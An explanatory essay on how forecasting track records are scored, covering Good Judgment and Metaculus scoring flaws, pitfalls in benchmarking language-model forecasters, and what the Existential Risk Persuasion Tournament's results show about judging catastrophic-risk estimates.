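The Good Judgment Project's data can help to settle this. Atanasov and colleagues drew on more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. Their main sample was 515 people who worked alone and had updated on at least ten questions. The researchers repeatedly split each person's questions into two random halves, measured updating habits in one half and used them to predict accuracy in the other. The most accurate people made frequent, small updates. The predicted Brier score was 0.39 for an untrained forecaster who made about 1.1 forecasts per question and 0.33 for one who made 2.8.

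The full scores used carry-forward, so a better score could reflect better judgement or just more activity. But the researchers also looked separately at people's first and last forecasts on each question. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last. People who made small updates, however, were more accurate from the start.

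Frequent updaters end up with better forecasts, which matters to anyone who relies on a forecast that stays in place for months. This may be partly because their last forecasts come later, when more is known, but frequent updating was still associated with accuracy after the researchers adjusted for timing. However, someone who asks an adviser a new question and wants one answer today should give little credit for a habit of updating. The benefit may also not appear everywhere. A comment on *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports no link between updating and better scores, but three people had made 51% of the 9,230 updates, so this is weak evidence.

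### A score that rewarded exaggeration

Daily scoring also led to a more serious mistake. Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that Good Judgment Open's score was not proper, so people could expect to score better by stating probabilities they didn't believe. The site weighted each score by the participation rate, the share of the question's duration for which the person had a forecast standing. But it measured the duration only up to the day the answer became known, so if a question planned for 100 days ended after ten, those ten days counted as the whole question instead of a tenth of it.

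In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it won't happen at all, and the question closes as "no" after a year. A forecaster says *p* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, and if it doesn't, they make up only two fifty-seconds of it. On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected score is

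0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*².

This is lowest when *p* is 74%. Someone who honestly says 10% can expect to score 0.081, and someone who says 74% can expect 0.026. Dividing by the planned length of the question fixes this. The two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 either way, and the best forecast is 10% again.

Many ordinary questions can resolve early only as "yes", such as whether a leader will leave office by a certain date. Sempere and Lawsen thought this had made the crowd's early forecasts that Thailand's prime minister would leave too high. They didn't suspect deliberate cheating, since forecasters can pick up a bad habit by treating the score as feedback. One question is weak evidence that this happened.

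Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the original government tournament, but other participants had voted not to fix it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. The flaw is unlikely to explain the Good Judgment Project's victory, since milder exaggeration improved scores by 10–20% in Sempere and Lawsen's examples, while Good Judgment said its superforecasters were 35–72% ahead of any other team. It is unclear whether the public site has since changed its rule. Lewis's 2023 revision still describes daily scoring and carry-forward, but does not discuss how the site weights questions that end early.

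### What Metaculus changed

In 2020 Metaculus ranked its users by a running total of points. Lewis objected that even the most accurate forecaster in the world would need a long time to overtake users who had been active for years. He didn't use Metaculus himself and said only that he believed its scores had problems similar to Good Judgment Open's.

Sempere and Lawsen noted in 2021 that Metaculus already had a correct way to score questions that end early. Metaculus averages each score over the whole planned life of a question and enters zero for the days after an early answer. Its example is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Only a "yes" can come before the deadline, so without the zeros a user could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. New users are often puzzled when they get a small score for being right early.

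Metaculus no longer uses points as its main score. As of August 2026, it uses a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, alongside the Peer score. Both still reward activity. Days before a user's first forecast count as zero, so anyone who expects a positive score benefits from starting early. Since March 2024, tournaments have ranked people by the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for every question they skip, and have divided prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. Someone who averages 10 on forty questions beats someone who averages 20 on fifteen by 400 to 300 and wins nearly twice as much prize money, even though the second person may well be the better forecaster.

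People can also get a good Peer score by copying the crowd forecast, because the score compares them with the average of everyone else's scores. Metaculus reports that its crowd forecast has a positive Peer score, and many tournament questions hide that forecast at first to prevent copying. The site also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the crowd forecast appears. These come closest to what the reader who wanted to compare Alice and Bob on shared days asked for, because they don't depend on how long a forecast has stood. However, each person still chooses which questions to answer.

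### Comparing people with language models

The same difficulties affect claims that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can forecast as well as people. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example with 50 events that each have a 50% chance and 50 that each have a 5% chance. Someone who knows only these rates scores 0.30, where lower is better. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but can't improve on 50% for the others scores 0.25. One who is clueless about the rare events but moderately good at predicting the 50% events scores 0.20. A benchmark based on average scores will rank the last of these highest, even if its users care mainly about rare events.

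Models can also work out the answers to some old questions without forecasting. Researchers often test models on old questions to avoid waiting for new ones to close, and they keep only those whose answers are known. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is being marked in 2025 can work out that the answer must be "no". They found that this kind of reasoning could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in a data set by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues.

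ForecastBench, which sets about 500 questions every two weeks, has fewer problems of this kind, according to Paleka and colleagues. But many of its questions follow a few templates, such as whether armed conflict will increase in a given region. Others come from prediction markets, where a model that finds the current price can match the human crowd by copying it. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it, which would be a relative score. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from November 2025, found its system indistinguishable from superforecasters on 498 ForecastBench questions. This result is strong evidence of how the system performs on those questions, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a different mix.

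The choice of questions can easily affect a score more than the choice of model. In a comparison of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Much of the variation between questions is unavoidable, since the same forecast can score well or badly depending on what happens. But if two models answer different questions, the worse one could easily get the better score.

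ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score and adding back the average difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. If the average difficulty is 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, a score of 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25 becomes 0.10, while a score of 0.10 on a question with a difficulty of 0.05 becomes 0.20. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) similarly subtracts the average score of all the systems on each question. Both methods judge difficulty at least partly by how well the other entrants did, so a system still gains from answering the questions on which its rivals are weakest, as Bob did with politics.

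In March 2026 ForecastBench began to report these adjusted scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Kučinskas and colleagues put superforecasters at 70.6% and the two best AI systems, xAI's Grok 4.20 and an ensemble from CassiAI, at 67.9%. These equal Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.21 on the 0-to-2 scale. The ensemble's name ends in "crowdadj", which suggests that it adjusts its answers to crowd forecasts, so some of its accuracy may come from human forecasters. Developers have released stronger models since March, so the order may have changed.

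## What forecasting records say about catastrophic risk

Lewis does not discuss forecasts of catastrophic risk in his 2020 post. He mentions the advice he was giving on COVID-19 and the value of pooled forecasts on "in house" topics. He doesn't say whether a good score on Good Judgment Open is a reason to trust a forecaster about human extinction, so applying his arguments to that question is an extrapolation.

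*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that the opinions of people with better judgement should count for more. Lewis gives superforecasters as one example of such people and subject-matter experts as the more common one, but doesn't say which to prefer if they disagree. Where experts are divided, his rule of thumb is to have little confidence in any answer. He thought his own field at the time, global catastrophic biological risks, was so little studied that he had few peers to consult. In such cases he imagines many reasonable people looking into the question and asks whether they would agree with him.

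### Scoring rare events

Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a series of unlikely events and another gives 6%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.007 each time an event doesn't happen, and the second's is better by 0.193 each time one does. The forecaster whose probability is right can expect to lead by 0.005 per question. By the formula for the length of a record, telling them apart takes about 63 independent questions if 1% is right and about 360 if 6% is right.

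A shorter record favours the lower forecast. Over 38 independent questions, a forecaster who gives each a 1% probability has a 33% chance of scoring better than one who gives each 6%, even if 6% is right. If 1% is right, the 6% forecaster has only a 6% chance of scoring better.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasters when probabilities are smaller. In a footnote, Lewis calls it "infamously insensitive" to rare events. The table shows how much better or worse a forecaster scores by saying 0.01% instead of 1%, under the Brier score and under a logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses. For comparison, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.5 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

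| Rule | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | better by 0.0002 | worse by 0.039 |
| Logarithmic | better by 0.010 | worse by 4.6 |

The logarithmic rule gives a hundredfold difference substantial weight, but Lewis's worry about small sets still applies. Suppose twenty independent events each have a 1% chance. There is an 82% chance that none happens, in which case someone who said 0.01% for each beats the honest forecaster who said 1%. Lewis compares this tactic to picking up change in front of a steamroller. The total lead is 0.004 under the Brier score, which is small next to the differences produced by a few ordinary questions. Under the logarithmic score it is 0.2, enough to matter on a leaderboard.

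Extinction raises a further problem that no scoring rule can fix. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the lowest forecast gets the best score, whatever the risk really was. There is also only one such question for any given date, and even the easier of the two comparisons above needs 63 questions. People who want to judge extinction forecasts by a track record therefore have to use a record on other questions.

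### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Tetlock, set out to collect such records. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they compared reasons and tried to persuade each other. The Institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasion. The figures below come from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and, for pathogens, from a post the Institute wrote with Bridget Williams.

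| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by a pathogen | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The last figure for experts comes from only seven biorisk specialists, half the number who started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

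Lewis's 2017 essay suggests one reason for caution about the experts. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but Lewis discounts their agreement because believers are probably more likely to enter the field. A similar selection effect could explain the experts' views on catastrophic risk. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the Institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. Williams warns that the biorisk specialists were unlikely to be representative of their field, and eight of the original fourteen were graduate students. Selection also affects the superforecasters, who earned the title mainly on questions that closed within a year or two. People who expect little to change often do well on such questions.

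The forecasts may also depend on how the Institute asked for them. When it surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested either group. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so both groups' figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

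### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report on those questions published by the Forecasting Research Institute that September, found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

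Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a short record makes people who expect nothing unusual look more accurate than they are.

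AI was the major exception. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcomes on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% |
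| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The overall tie therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more questions about AI benchmarks and fewer about hydrogen might have put the experts clearly ahead.

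The results are some evidence that superforecasters underestimate the danger from AI as well as its progress, but the four AI outcomes are close to a single observation, because the same general advance in language models lies behind all of them. Faster progress also doesn't establish how dangerous AI is. In a later project, Karger's team brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Yet, as Karger told Rodriguez, both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100 at about 90%. Their estimates were also much closer for a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%. This suggests that the sceptics mainly expected the danger to arrive later. If so, surprisingly fast progress should worry them somewhat,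 though it wouldn't prove the worried group right.

### Why accuracy did not predict views on extinction

The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. It found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of each long-run risk it examined were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

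One reading is that short-run questions contain almost no information about who is right about extinction. The tournament's results support this, because the people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who give the same forecasts get the same score however the questions turn out, so those questions can't show which of them has the better view of 2100. The later project also supports this reading. Participants said how they would change their minds depending on how various short-run questions turned out. The groups were 25 percentage points apart, and the best question would on average have narrowed that gap by only about one point by 2030. In the interview, Karger was clearly disappointed by this.

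The other reading is that the test was too weak to find a real link. A score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, especially when several of the questions are related, and noise shrinks correlations. In the US government competition described earlier, the correlation between people's accuracy in two halves of a season was as low as 0.36. If the tournament's scores were about that reliable, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and estimates of extinction risk would have appeared as about 0.15, which is on the edge of statistical significance with 169 people. Any link would also have been harder to detect because nearly all the participants were good forecasters, so their skill varied little.

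Both readings are probably partly right. The null result is evidence against a strong link but doesn't rule out a modest one. Superforecasters, who had the long records, did give the lower estimates, but the 38 answers give no reason to think those records made them more accurate than the experts on this kind of subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute expects the next batch of answers in 2030. The most useful questions will be those on which the two sides disagree now, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and describes extending track-record methods to long-range questions as an open problem. Frequent tournaments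 would reduce the noise, but they won't help much if worried and sceptical forecasters keep giving the same short-run forecasts as each other.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (July 2026) finds strong evidence that a preference for earlier rewards affects real forecasts. A failure or disruption usually becomes apparent sooner than its absence, so, according to the paper, this preference should inflate estimates of risk in areas such as pandemics and geopolitics, and do so more at long range. The larger effect at long range is a prediction, since half of the forecasts in the data looked less than four months ahead. The preference also seems unlikely to explain estimates of extinction risk, because nobody could collect a reward for predicting extinction.

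### Other signs of good judgement

If scores can't settle the matter, people may look for other signs of skill. The commenter who in 2020 preferred to ask which forecasters other forecasters respect acknowledged that this test favours fluent talkers, that it may reflect demographic or ideological bias, and that forecasters may be too impressed by complicated explanations. Outsiders can't easily find out who respects whom. Forecasters also need some way to judge each other. They can check forecasts against outcomes on ordinary questions but not on extinction, so their respect there may follow agreement more than skill.

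There is now some evidence on how well people judge forecasters from their reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used people's ratings of written explanations from the original government tournament. These ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy, so they were informative, but the correlation was only 0.07 for single forecasts. The commenter was right to worry about eloquence, because the raters gave a lot of credit for length, which had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings and practically none with the accuracy of individual forecasts.

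The Institute tried another substitute in its tournament. It asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and called success at this "intersubjective accuracy". The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Intersubjective accuracy can be measured without waiting until 2100, but predicting what others believe doesn't show whether they are right. People often assume that others think as they do, and this causes the smallest errors when their own views are close to the middle. Someone with an unusually high estimate could therefore score badly even if the estimate was correct. The Institute treats intersubjective accuracy as something to test against later outcomes.

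The third approach, from the 2026 study of explanations, is the best tested of the three. The researchers listed 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of statistics, confirmation bias and oversimplification, and had the language model GPT-4o mark each explanation from 0 to 2 on every pattern. They used 55,463 explanations of at least ten words, taking only the first one each person wrote on a yes/no question. They then combined the marks into one score using a statistical model, with the weight of each pattern fitted to the outcomes.

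The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The correlations for older text-analysis methods were 0.06 and 0.39. When the researchers applied the same weights to a separate set of forecasts, made after GPT-4o's training data ended, the correlations were still 0.16 and 0.46. The previous year's accuracy was a better guide than the explanations for ranking forecasters, but a worse one for judging single forecasts. The method was much better at identifying weak reasoning than at separating good from excellent. Among forecasters, a rise in score was associated with three times as much improvement in accuracy within the lowest third of scores as within the highest third.

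This method needs only one written explanation and no track record, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody can score. It could probably help screen out careless arguments about catastrophic risk. But the model's weights come from geopolitical questions that closed within weeks or months, and some of the weights may not apply to such risks. For single forecasts, describing an outcome as inevitable or impossible counted in forecasters' favour, although extreme confidence counted heavily against them. When most short-run questions end without a dramatic event, forecasters who call such events impossible will often be right. When the model rated forecasters instead of single forecasts, "inside view" reasoning, which focuses on the details of a case instead of similar past cases, counted against them. Arguments about human extinction have few similar past cases to draw on, so the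 model might score them poorly even if they are sound.

### Using estimates that nobody can check

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, first posted in July 2020, Lewis advises against replacing an uncertain 12% with "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely", because this throws away information. He would rather give the 12% with its resilience, meaning how far he expects it to move. A forecaster might add that another five hours of work would probably shift the estimate by six points, or give a range for what the median superforecaster would say. Lewis recommends such comparisons when nobody expects to learn the true value, since even then people can check how well they predict their own later views.

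This works for extinction too, since a forecaster can find out what superforecasters think without waiting until 2100. But a resilient estimate can still be wrong. In the tournament, months of argument barely moved either group's estimate, even though the two differed by a factor of six and at least one must have been substantially wrong.

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, first posted in August 2022, Lewis objects to calling work on a one-in-a-thousand risk "Pascal's mugging", in which a huge imagined payoff makes up for a negligible chance. He proposes one in a million as a very conservative threshold, above which people shouldn't dismiss a risk on these grounds. Airline pilots train for engine failures even though a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours. Lewis thinks the risks he works on are much more likely than an airliner crash, but says he would keep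 working on them even if they all proved as unlikely as an asteroid strike.

By this standard, even the superforecasters' 0.012% for extinction from a pathogen is 120 times too high to dismiss. The choice between the groups' estimates matters more for deciding how much to spend. Lewis accepts that, other things being equal, work on a risk is orders of magnitude less promising if the risk is orders of magnitude lower. Someone who switched from the biorisk specialists' estimate to the superforecasters' would have to divide the expected benefit of preventing such an extinction by 84.
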